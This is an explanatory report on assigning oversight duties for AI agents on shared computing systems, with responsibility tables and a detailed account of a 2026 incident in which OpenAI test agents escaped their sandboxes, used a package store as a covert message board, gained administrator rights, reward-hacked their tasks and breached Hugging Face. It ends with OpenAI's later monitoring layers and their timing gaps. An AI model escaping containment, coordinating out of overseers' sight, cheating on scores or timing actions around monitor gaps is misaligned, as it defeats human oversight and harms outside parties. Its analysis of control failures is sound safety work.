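# Who is responsible for checking an AI system inside a shared computing system

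## What a shared computing system is and which checking tasks must be assigned

A shared computing system is a set of machines, storage, accounts and services that several people, teams or programs use at the same time. A typical example is a company's computing cluster, which has many linked machines, a scheduler that assigns jobs to them, a shared file store, a source code repository, and accounts that control who can open what. Each job on the cluster, such as running a nightly backup or training an AI model, is called a workload. Workloads can disrupt each other. One that fills the shared disk stops everyone else's work, and one that overwrites a shared file causes problems for whoever opens it next.

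An ordinary program does this sort of damage in fairly predictable ways, because a programmer wrote its steps in advance. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it run programs, change files or use online services over many steps, which nobody writes in advance. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which Australia's Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to proceed with the task, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next round.

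So whoever approves an agent can be less sure what it will do than someone approving a program. Six cyber-security agencies from five countries warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026; announced in CISA, 2026) that identical instructions can lead an agent to different actions. In their invented example, a company uses an agent to install software updates and gives it broad write access to its files. Someone outside the IT group asks it to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. Its permissions allow it to delete the logs, even though an investigator would need their record of which account did what and when.

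Agents also act faster than people can read, and one specification can run as dozens of copies. Reid and colleagues note that any flaw then repeats in every copy, whereas human workers would make different mistakes. An agent may start other agents to share the work. If someone stops the first agent but the stop does not reach the others, they keep running unsupervised.

Many agents work under the login of the person who started them, or under a shared credential, meaning one password or key that many programs use. The log then records that the account deleted a file, but not which program did so or on whose behalf.

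Agents on a shared system can mislead each other without exchanging a message. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. One agent invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a fitting name in the shared file store, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for four days, although people kept telling them that no list existed, until a person intervened and ended the search. The episode only wasted time, but a company with agents on its own cluster would want to know in advance who is responsible for intervening.

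The usual precaution is a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. Sandboxes can fail, and the question of who should notice became urgent in July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI escaped theirs and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), an analysts' column on a technology news site, centres on this incident.

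### The parties and the seven questions

A developer or researcher usually starts the agent to get a job done. Every shared service the agent uses should have an owner, such as the team that runs the file store or the code repository. A monitor, which is a program and often another AI model, tracks what the agent does and raises alerts. These go to an on-call responder, the staff member whose turn it is to answer at any hour. Security staff deal with intrusions, and some firms also have a safety team that studies how agents misbehave. Managers accept or refuse risks on the firm's behalf, and a board oversees them. Often an outside supplier built the model or the whole agent.

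Seven questions bring out whether these parties have divided the checking among themselves:

1. Who approved the agent and its access?
2. Who owns the shared services it touches?
3. What watches it?
4. Who receives the alert?
5. Who may stop it?
6. Who may let it restart?
7. Who checks the checkers?

Only the question about watching allows a program for an answer. The others need a person.

Published guidance covers approval and monitoring better than stopping and restarting. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has one of the more concrete divisions of duties. Leaders set the permitted uses and the rules for escalation, which means passing a problem to someone with more authority or the right expertise. Product teams build, test and monitor the agent. Cyber-security teams set baseline protections and probe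 for weaknesses, and users follow the policies and report faults. None of these groups is explicitly responsible for stopping an agent or deciding that it may run again. IMDA's example from the accounting firm PwC Singapore has the same gap. It describes an application that drafts report sections, with an accountable owner, a team that advises on risk, a team that builds and monitors, and specialists who review each draft. The gap is probably acceptable for drafting reports, since a reviewer can throw a bad draft away, but it matters more on a cluster that hundreds of people rely on.

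SiliconANGLE's analysts saw the same imbalance in companies, with plenty of work on identities, permissions and live monitoring, and much less on recovery. This is an impression from talking to security chiefs and vendors at trade events, not a survey result. Their explanation is plausible. Suppose an agent changed a customer record, triggered a payment and sent the customer a message. Restoring last night's database would undo the change to the record, but not the payment or the message. Before anything resumes, someone who knows the business has to decide which of the agent's actions should stand.

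Monitors also need checking, because a monitor's own reports cannot show that it catches every violation. If a control reports zero violations, either there were none or the control missed them, and the report looks the same in both cases. Goujon (2026) makes this point in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, a conceptual preprint by an IBM architect that reports no empirical results. Goujon proposes comparing two records kept by different parties, one on the side of the resource (such as the file store) and one on the side of the control, and looking for actions that appear only in the resource's record. This works only if the agent cannot edit the records, which is why the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want agents isolated in environments with no write access to logs. Human reviewers need checking as well. Reid and colleagues suggest mixing known-bad outputs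 into those awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers catch under a normal workload.

### Responsible and accountable

The responsible person does a task, and the accountable person answers for whether it was done properly. An engineer who reads the night's alerts is responsible for reading them, while the head of security, who drew up the rota and would have to explain a missed alert, is accountable. SiliconANGLE's analysts separate both from liability, the legal obligation to bear the cost, which a contract may place on someone else.

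Several people can easily share responsibility for a task, but accountability is harder to share, and a program cannot be accountable. An organisation can dismiss or sue a person, but Reid and colleagues observe that these threats have no effect on an agent. They want an identifiable party to be accountable for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the limits placed on it.

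Some published schemes let the chain of responsibility end at software. IMDA would let an organisation tie an agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Goujon's responsibility matrix assigns both the work of detecting deadlocks between agents and accountability for it to a "system role", a component that mediates between them. Neither is wrong as engineering, but somebody still has to answer for the supervising agent or the mediator. Unless the organisation records who that is, an investigator will be unable to trace responsibility beyond the software.

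### A worked example: one coding agent on a company cluster

Organisations often record such a division in a table that uses four letters to show each party's role. R marks a party that performs the task, A the party accountable for it, C one that is consulted, and I one that is informed.

At a hypothetical company, a developer starts a coding agent, bought from an outside supplier, to repair failing software tests overnight. The agent has its own account and may change one branch of the code repository, use a fixed share of the machines and write to one folder. The allocation of checking tasks below is one reasonable choice among several.

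| Task | Developer who starts the agent | Service owners | Monitor | On-call responder | Security and safety teams | Managers and board | Outside supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent and its access | R (makes the request) | C | | I | C | A (line manager) | C |
| Look after the shared services | I | R/A (each for its own service) | | I | C | I | |
| Watch the agent | I | C | R | I | A (head of security) | | C |
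| Receive the alert | I | I | | R | A (head of security) | I | |
| Stop the agent | R | R | R (pause only) | R/A | R | I | I |
| Let it restart | C | C | | C | R (investigates) | A (line manager) | C |
| Check the checkers | | C | | C | C | R/A (auditors who report to the board) | |

The row for stopping has many Rs so that whoever sees the problem first may stop the agent. The on-call responder is accountable for whether anyone does. Similarly, in Goujon's matrix, three roles may trigger the emergency stop and one is accountable.

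The developer wants the tests repaired and is badly placed to judge whether the agent is safe to restart, so the security team investigates and the line manager decides. This arrangement is also imperfect, because the same manager approved the agent and may prefer to find that the approval was sound. That is one reason for the auditors in the bottom row.

The supplier is not marked accountable (A) for any task. The company is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, and IMDA holds that deployers remain accountable for what their agents do, whoever built them. The company can write the supplier's obligations into a contract, and reconsider the deployment if the supplier will not provide logs or access controls.

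Suppose no one is accountable for restarting a paused agent. At two in the morning, the monitor pauses an agent because it has opened a folder unrelated to the tests. The on-call responder confirms the pause and leaves a note. At nine, the developer finds the job halted and restarts it, since no rule forbids that. The agent opens the folder again, even though everyone did their own job. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning accountability to roles in advance for roughly this reason. An inquiry sometimes finds no decisive mistake because the harm came from many steps that were each reasonable.

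Making two people accountable for the same task can be as bad as making no one accountable. If the table makes both the on-call responder and the repository owner accountable for stopping the agent, each has a reason to wait for the other, since the responder may know the agent better and the owner may know the repository better. They may also disagree, with one restarting a job that the other stopped.

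Goujon's matrix deliberately uses two As, though, to mean that both people must sign. A new policy for the agents takes effect only after two signatures, while either of two roles can order an immediate restriction alone. This asymmetry makes sense because waiting for a second signature on an approval loses the company some time, while waiting for one on a stop would leave the agent running.

### Older models and where they stop fitting

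Organisations have long had to coordinate unreliable people, and Reid and colleagues think much of what they learned carries over to agents, including giving each role the fewest permissions it needs, separating duties, keeping audit trails and vetting suppliers. Practices that assume a human pace or a lasting, punishable individual do not carry over. Escalation rules that work for people are overwhelmed when agents generate the alerts, and an agent's identity may last only as long as its task. Messages between agents can also drift into forms that people cannot follow, which makes even a complete audit trail useless.

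The best-known scheme for dividing duties between two organisations comes from cloud computing, where a customer rents machines from a provider. Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, AWS is responsible for everything from the physical security of its buildings to the software that splits one physical machine into several virtual ones. The customer is responsible for the operating system on its rented machine, the applications and the firewall settings. AWS calls its part security "of" the cloud and the customer's part security "in" the cloud.

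The supplier can be responsible for safe default settings and usable audit records, and the company for how much access it grants. SiliconANGLE's analysts add that both sides must agree before launch on duties such as setting thresholds for human approval and preserving evidence.

The trouble is that the cloud model sorts duties by layer of technology, and a single task of an agent passes through all the layers. The analysts imagine an agent with legitimate access to customer records and to email that sends the records to the wrong person. The provider's machines worked, the customer's permissions were as the customer had set them, and the outcome was still a leak. Whether the agent should have sent that message is a question that belongs to no layer. (The column is careless with its own distinction: it treats the Hugging Face breach as unauthorised in one place and as authorised but inappropriate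 in another. The email case stands without it.)

Who can be assigned these tasks also depends on where the AI system operates. On its own cluster, one organisation can fill in every row of the table. Reid and colleagues contrast this with settings where several organisations share agreed rules, and with the open internet, where no authority covers everyone. Once the coding agent contacts an outside service owned by an unknown party, the on-call responder can halt the agent but cannot undo anything it did there.

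Separation of duties, a practice much older than the cloud, means that nobody may both request and approve a consequential action. For example, the clerk who enters a payment does not release it. In the table, the developer requests and the manager approves. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend separate roles for AI agents that coordinate, read and act, a ban on agents changing their own permissions, and human review of any request to delete logs. They also insist that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval.

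The principle weakens when the requester and the approver are not really independent. A developer who approves a change that their own agent wrote formally satisfies it, since the log shows two accounts, but the only person with an interest in the outcome has done both jobs. An agent that lacks a permission may also pass its request to an agent that has it, and the receiving agent tends to treat the request as already approved. Reid and colleagues would therefore check authority again at each sensitive step.

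Letting one agent approve another's work is even more doubtful. The agencies accept approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions and add a human for high-stakes ones. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A second agent is therefore a weaker check than a second clerk, and a second copy of the same model is presumably weaker still.

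That pushes the work back onto human approvers, who tire and start to approve by reflex after enough requests. Reid and colleagues propose capping each reviewer's load and slowing or pausing the agents when requests exceed the cap. Another way is to ask people less often. IMDA describes how one company, Dayos, handles support tickets. An agent closes the 60% of tickets that are minor and fully reversible, such as password resets, once the user confirms, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For the next 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must sign off before it acts. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions.

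## How OpenAI staff handled the warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and they investigated more than once. Most of what outsiders know comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The company was describing its own failure, but it hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate the key findings. The report names no staff and identifies teams only by function, so most of the people who made the decisions below are known only by their role.

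The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks and measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing such work, to find out the most they could do. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells. Most of the activity came from agents on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

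Each agent under test worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access. Agents need software packages, so OpenAI used JFrog's Artifactory to host a shared package store that could fetch them from the internet. Agents in training used the same store. OpenAI intended most of the agents in both groups to work alone.

### Sightings in May and June

The trouble began in training on 12 May, when an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents came across notes like this and added their own, until the store also served as a message board. The login that OpenAI had given them let them write files, so they did not have to break in. By 26 May agents had found a way to reach the internet through the store, partly by using information on the board.

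Around that date an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say which team this was, whom it told or whether anyone considered stopping the training. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, reported that the company had known since late May, though it would be more exact to say that a team had known. The leaders who ran the response in July had not heard of the board, so the team either told no one else or told people who did not pass it on to those leaders.

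OpenAI apparently missed another sign altogether. The independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller later found that agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He called this a missed chance to prevent the larger attack. The researchers who reviewed his evidence stressed that nothing showed an actual breach in May. OpenAI answered that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went further than OpenAI's August report described. The probing would also have been hard to spot at the time because OpenAI had allowed that training run to browse the web, so traffic to a popular site was not suspicious in itself.

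On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the store. The clearest warning came the next day, when a security tool raised an alert about a program scanning machines on the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required."

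OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. One possible reason is that ExploitGym exists to make agents attack software, so an attack alert traced to it can seem already explained. But the tasks were supposed to stay inside the sandboxes, and the store also served other people's work. The responders also seem to have missed the administrator rights, since OpenAI credits that discovery to the investigation of 5 July.

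OpenAI does not say whom the on-call staff advised, and the word "advised" leaves unclear who made the decision. The staff may have advised the researchers running the test. If so, security told the people with the greatest interest in finishing the test that they could carry on, which gave them little reason to ask again.

### The outage and the restart

Agents kept using their administrator rights for another week. Late on 4 July, the volume of their activity made the store unavailable, and on 5 July responders investigated and opened a security incident. They found an account and add-ons that no one at OpenAI had authorised, and concluded that the agents had controlled the store as administrators. OpenAI took the store offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials.

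A rebuilt store was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after responders opened the incident. OpenAI blocked the weakness that the agents had used to become administrators, told JFrog about it and stopped giving new workloads the shared login. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

At this point, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI's companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that rebuilding the store, which was part of the response, had also cleared the board from the working system.

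The server repair was quick and competent. But before restarting the tests, staff also needed to know whether agents that had spent weeks getting around their limits would do it again, and there is no sign that anyone asked. Some of the agents ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the first board was open. Wiping the board did not change habits the model had picked up in training. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet through the rebuilt store, and that afternoon they had a new board.

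### Nine days from the breach to the link

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that about 1,200 agents were on the board and that some 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several of the company's clusters.

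Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, a security tool flagged unusual activity in accounts connected to the store. The alert led OpenAI to the answer, although the activity came from agents attacking OpenAI's own research cluster, which OpenAI describes as separate from the Hugging Face compromise. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents had gained control of a machine in the cluster and read hundreds of stored secrets.

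On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left with an outside storage service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's store in its own investigation. Neither company could have been sure from its own records, so they needed something like the comparison of records that Goujon recommends.

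OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public account, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but the account leaves out how much OpenAI depended on Hugging Face to link that attack to the breach there. It also omits the sightings in May and June and the incident of 5 July. According to Reuters's sources, cited in The News International's *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?*, staff made the connection only after Hugging Face had published its post. The sources date the confirmation to the weekend of 18 and 19 July, slightly earlier than OpenAI does.

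### One login for many programs

Each of these signs was harder to interpret because many research workloads used the same credential for the store, which OpenAI acknowledges was "by design." An engineer looking after the store could see a strange file and still not know whose agent had put it there or which researcher to call.

OpenAI knew about this kind of risk. It lists "insufficient attribution" of a model's network actions among the dangers its controls were meant to reduce. The shared login made actions harder to attribute at the one service that nearly every agent could reach. It also made a targeted response difficult, because revoking the login would cut off everyone who used it.

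The 27 June responders connected the scanning with ExploitGym, so activity under a shared login can still be attributed. But someone has to investigate to learn what a log entry would otherwise show, and people investigate only what already worries them. Removing the login on 5 and 6 July did not fix the problem. According to the timeline in OpenAI's companion post, an agent rebuilt the message board on 8 July without logging in, so its use of the store was not tied even to the shared name.

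### Monitors that were running elsewhere

OpenAI already had a monitor suited to this problem. Its models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act, and another AI model can read it and raise an alert. Before the breach, OpenAI monitored many of its large training runs and a significant majority of its staff's use of coding agents this way, but it did not monitor the ExploitGym tests.

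Anyone reading what the agents wrote would have found warnings. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized", and others noted that the activity on the board was hacking and declined to join in. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

That estimate is probably somewhat generous, since OpenAI had used what it learned from its investigation to improve the monitor's detection of this type of behaviour. More importantly, an alert is only useful if the person who receives it stops something. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a different tool raised an alert. People investigated it and found the board, but the test went on. A monitor that quoted the agents' own words might have been more persuasive than a report of network scanning, but no one can know.

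In its first account, OpenAI said it had deliberately turned off the safeguards it uses in its products because the test was meant to measure what the models could do. That is a good reason to switch off filters that block a model's answers, which would have distorted the measurement, but a poor reason to leave out a read-only monitor, which doesn't change an agent's score unless someone intervenes.

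### Partial views

Ranjit Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, an article in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, that teams at OpenAI and Hugging Face saw the agents' activity as different kinds of problem. In his account, a researcher reading a transcript could see odd behaviour within one task, security staff could see suspicious use of credentials or the network, and whoever ran the store could see a service fault. Hugging Face saw an intrusion. Each view suggested its own response, such as correcting a task, blocking some traffic or rebuilding a server, but none suggested asking whether the tests as a whole should go on.

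In his view, more reviewers would not have solved this unless their findings contributed to one judgment about the whole evaluation. A reviewer can understand everything that happened in one task and still miss that a discovery from it changed what agents did in a hundred others.

Singh's argument fits the events of 5 July well. People saw a broken service and repaired it, and the leaders in charge lacked the information that would have made it look like anything else. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, writing that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident.

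The explanation that specialists were seeing different things fits 27 June less well. That day's responders had connected the network traffic to the test that caused it and to the message board. They had the fullest picture anyone at OpenAI is known to have had before the breach, and they advised carrying on. Eight days later, the leaders of the response had not heard of the board, although on-call response staff had found it. That looks like a more ordinary fault, a failure to pass information up and along within one function. Clearer handover notes might have fixed it, but a joint committee of researchers and security staff might not have.

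What the responders may have lacked is clearer in an earlier report. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, written for the research institute Data & Society, drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, not on this breach. They distinguish four things that people need in order to oversee an agent:

- knowledge of what the system can do and how it fails
- sufficient observation of what it is doing
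- control over its permissions and its course
- timely intervention when something goes wrong

Intervention depends on the other three, because the ability to pause a system is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to do it. On 27 June, observation seems to have been fairly good, and a stop was apparently possible, since the staff advised against stopping the run. Knowledge was the weak part, as there is no indication that the responders knew that agents had been using the store in this way in training since May, or how far they could get with it.

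OpenAI's president, Brockman, said something similar in *The Defender’s Window*: "We underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models." This explanation is incomplete. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigations which concentrate on the models' behaviour, rather than on the environment and management's decisions, risk helping the company defend itself. People chose the shared login, left out the monitor and restarted the tests, and those choices would need explaining even if the models had been weaker.

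Passi and Singh call what users hand to an agent "delegated discretion." When users give an agent a goal instead of a specific action, they also let it choose the procedure. OpenAI delegated a great deal of discretion. Some agents had far more room to reason than its products allow, and the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

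Checking results does not reveal how an agent used that discretion. In the biology laboratory, scientists asked an agent to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies. It used the speed of a single fly instead, and by chance the number was close enough to pass. The team found the shortcut only by going through the agent's steps. According to OpenAI, most of the ExploitGym agents on the board already had the right answer to their task by cheating, and its scoring program did not check how they got it.

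Passi and Singh also caution against blaming whoever was closest to a failure. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure that others shaped. The responder who gave the advice on 27 June is an obvious candidate. Other people had approved the test and designed the login, and the responder probably had no rule for when messages between agents count as an incident, since OpenAI later promised to write such rules. The advice was still wrong, but someone in a better position might well have given it too.

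### Repeated decisions to carry on

Singh also draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. She described how NASA came to accept technical problems by repeatedly judging the risk manageable. Each decision to fly became a reason to accept the next problem. She called this the "normalization of deviance." It can happen without anyone breaking a rule, because the sense of what is normal shifts a little each time.

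Singh sees a similar danger in restarting a repaired service. The restart feels like a return to normal, and people treat the repair as reason enough to continue without asking what the earlier failures mean for the test as a whole.

The dates seem to support him, with a sighting in late May, advice to carry on in June and a restart in July. But OpenAI's trouble in July looks more like forgetting than habituation. In Vaughan's process, the same organisation must keep seeing a problem and keep deciding that it is tolerable. The leaders of 5 July did not know about the earlier sightings, so they could not have grown used to them.

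Her idea may fit the researchers better. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns its score in a way the test's designers did not intend, as a long-standing problem found in all current frontier language models. Staff who see models cheat every week, and who patch most of the tricks they find, might well regard a message board as just another trick. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require the internal messages from late May.

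Singh's remedy applies whichever reading is right. He wants OpenAI's safety team to assess the findings of both research and security staff before any further work goes ahead. The team should be able to demand changes beyond the repaired service and to withhold approval for a restart, and the company should record its reasons. On 6 July this rule would have required someone to ask the other teams what they had seen, and the staff on call on 27 June could have answered. It would probably have delayed a test by a few days. However, a safety team that had to clear every restart would soon approve them without proper review, so the rule needs a threshold. A reasonable one would be evidence that agents had taken control of a shared service.

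### What OpenAI concedes and what it disputes

In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a companion post published the same day, it wrote that they "should have," conceding that staff ought to have responded sooner. Metz and Stone quoted the weaker wording, and the Reuters report in The Straits Times used the stronger. The stronger wording fits the evidence better, at least for 27 June, when responders had the relevant facts.

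Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. These two faults need different remedies. OpenAI missed the probing of 13 May, which better monitoring might have caught. It saw the board on 27 June but did not act, which is a matter of judgment and authority.

Reuters had reported on the monitoring in July, before OpenAI published any of this. According to The News International's account of that report, four people familiar with OpenAI's testing said that the company runs several model assessments at once and that the data sometimes exceeds what its monitoring can handle. Reuters was also told that staff had found monitoring systems disconnected, but it could not confirm a link to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the report contained "several inaccuracies," but The News International does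 not specify which ones.

In its later account, OpenAI said that the monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these tests at all. It neither confirmed nor rebutted the claim about overload. Both explanations may be true, since a company short of monitoring capacity has to leave something unmonitored, and OpenAI has since said that it is putting significantly more computing power into monitoring. But Reuters's sources were anonymous, and their claim that data "sometimes" exceeded capacity does not show that it did so in June or July.

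A more damaging report came out on 29 September. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times article about two employees who wrote to top executives months before the breach, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said no additional security measures followed. Marcus is a longstanding critic of the company and calls for replacing its management, but the Times reporters had seen the messages themselves, so the account does not rely only on the employees' memory.

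In the cases of Singh's partial views and the unlucky advice of 27 June, the problem was that the right person did not know. But if this account is accurate, executives knew that monitoring was thin and chose speed, and better handovers between teams would not have changed that choice. The emails do not show that anyone at the top knew about the message board, and OpenAI's August report does not mention the emails.

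### The seven questions at OpenAI

1. Who approved the agents and their access? OpenAI names no one. If the emails are as the Times describes them, executives had at least heard an objection to the testing arrangements and decided to proceed.

2. Who owned the shared services? OpenAI did, since it hosted the store itself and JFrog only supplied the software. Some team rebuilt it overnight, but whether that team had a say in which agents could write to it is unclear.

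3. What watched the agents? Security tools watched for unusual network and account activity, and other monitoring caught the outage. Nothing read the agents' reasoning during these tests.

4. Who received the alerts? Responders did, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The team that noticed the board in late May had seen it without any alert that OpenAI mentions, and apparently had no dependable way of passing it on.

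5. Who could stop the tests? On-call staff could advise on it in June, and responders did it on 19 July. OpenAI has since promised to settle who decides such things, which suggests that the answer was unclear. Stopping everything also took a while. OpenAI reported all work on the research model's family shut down by 23 July, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

6. Who could let them restart? Someone allowed cyber tests to resume on 7 July, and OpenAI does not say who. The leaders of the response could not have weighed the message board in that decision, because they did not know about it.

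7. Who checked the checkers? Nobody is known to have reviewed the advice of 27 June before the breach. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board-level Safety and Security Committee, but they enter its account as reviewers of the investigation and the repairs. When journalists questioned Greg Brockman two days after the disclosure, he avoided answering because the company was still investigating, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported. The checks that did uncover something came largely from outside. Hugging Face's records confirmed the link in July, and Wiedermann-Moeller found the probing from May that OpenAI's own review had not fully described.

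## OpenAI's new monitors, paging rules and power to stop a run

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI changed how it monitors its AI agents, whom it pages when one misbehaves and how staff stop an agent. During the July tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had not been monitoring the agents' reasoning, and the staff who received warnings had let the tests continue. The company described the changes in instalments, beginning on 18 August with *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Almost all the figures on how well the changes work come from OpenAI, often through reporters' summaries of its posts.

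OpenAI first expanded its monitoring. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of all tests that involve tools and all reinforcement learning with tools (training in which a model earns rewards for its results). On 7 August, it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. By late October, OpenAI was also monitoring all of its staff's traffic with Codex, its coding agent.

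OpenAI said in August that the monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to produce their output. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* called that a fifth of the machine, which overstates it because the percentage applies only to the work under monitoring.

### From the model's activity to a person

Suppose an agent has to answer a question without internet access and starts looking for a way around the restriction. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, between that moment and a human response. The early layers use little enough compute to run on a lot of traffic, while the later ones use more and check less of it.

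Layer 0 consists of activation probes, lightweight programs that check a model's internal state for patterns often associated with bad behaviour. That state changes with each small piece of text the model produces. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, the company tunes the probes to catch as many risks as possible and accepts false alarms as a result. It also sends on a random 5% of unflagged activity for further checking, because it is still studying whether the probes detect new kinds of misbehaviour.

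Layer 1 is a reviewer, another AI model that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use. The reviewer has the same context that the agent had when it acted. Training runs of the most advanced models and staff use of Codex skip the probes and go straight to this layer. NDTV Profit says this is because of the probes' sensitivity, presumably because a filter that flags most of the traffic would barely reduce how much the reviewer has to read.

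For that traffic, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. An agent that works for hours within one turn could therefore do a lot of work before its reasoning is reviewed. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes.

If the reviewer flags something, an agent investigates it in Layer 2. This agent can look up the test's purpose, read the monitored agent's full transcripts and run code in a closed environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses two kinds of investigating agent. Security investigators look for cases in which someone may need to step in, such as a sandbox escape, while alignment investigators look for conduct worth studying later. This sorting determines whether anyone is paged, so a mistake could leave an urgent case waiting for researchers to read.

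Layer 3 applies only to sensitive workloads. It compares the transcript with network logs and other records before alerting a person, much as Goujon proposed comparing two separately kept records. For example, if an agent's request to an outside address appears from the transcript to have failed, the network log would show whether anything went out.

### The 30-minute rule

When the system finds a likely violation of what OpenAI calls a critical security boundary, it sends its highest-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can determine conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

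The rule reverses the burden of proof. The responders on 27 June explained their alert but did not show it was false, since agents really were scanning the network. Under the new rule, their explanation would not have been enough to keep the test running if the system had ranked the alert at the highest priority.

Separately from the 30-minute rule, OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes after the monitors surface the activity. If the reviewer checks every half hour and each later step takes its full allotted time, an agent could work for about an hour and a half before a pause. That would still have been quick enough for the July breach, which unfolded over many hours, but it leaves less margin against an agent that needs only minutes to do something irreversible, such as sending a message.

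OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt about how firm the duty to stop a run is. In its August report on the breach, OpenAI wrote that paged responders "have the option to end the relevant experiments", but also that the teams are expected to pause if they cannot clear the alert. The difference matters to a responder deciding whether to interrupt a colleague's training run in the middle of the night. With three teams paged, each may also wait for another to decide. The company was building a fallback that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

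OpenAI has acknowledged that alerts outside frontier training reach staff only during office hours and that alerts on internal Codex traffic are switched off, according to *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). The article, from the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, compares the laboratories' disclosures up to 30 October.

Responding only during office hours would have worked poorly in 2026, because the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at a weekend. The July breach also grew out of tests, not training, so if the office-hours statement is read literally, an alert from a similar test could wait until Monday. OpenAI had said in August that its most severe alerts page someone around the clock, which is consistent with that statement if only less severe alerts wait.

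OpenAI has relied on staff who use agents in their own work to check those agents. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built for long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways earlier tests had not caught. The company paused access, added a monitor that follows a whole session, and then restored access to some users. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may continue the work if the alarm was false. The person who asked for the work therefore also judges the alarm. This arrangement is tolerable when a mistake stays within one session, but separation of duties is supposed to prevent it.

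### The run of 20 September

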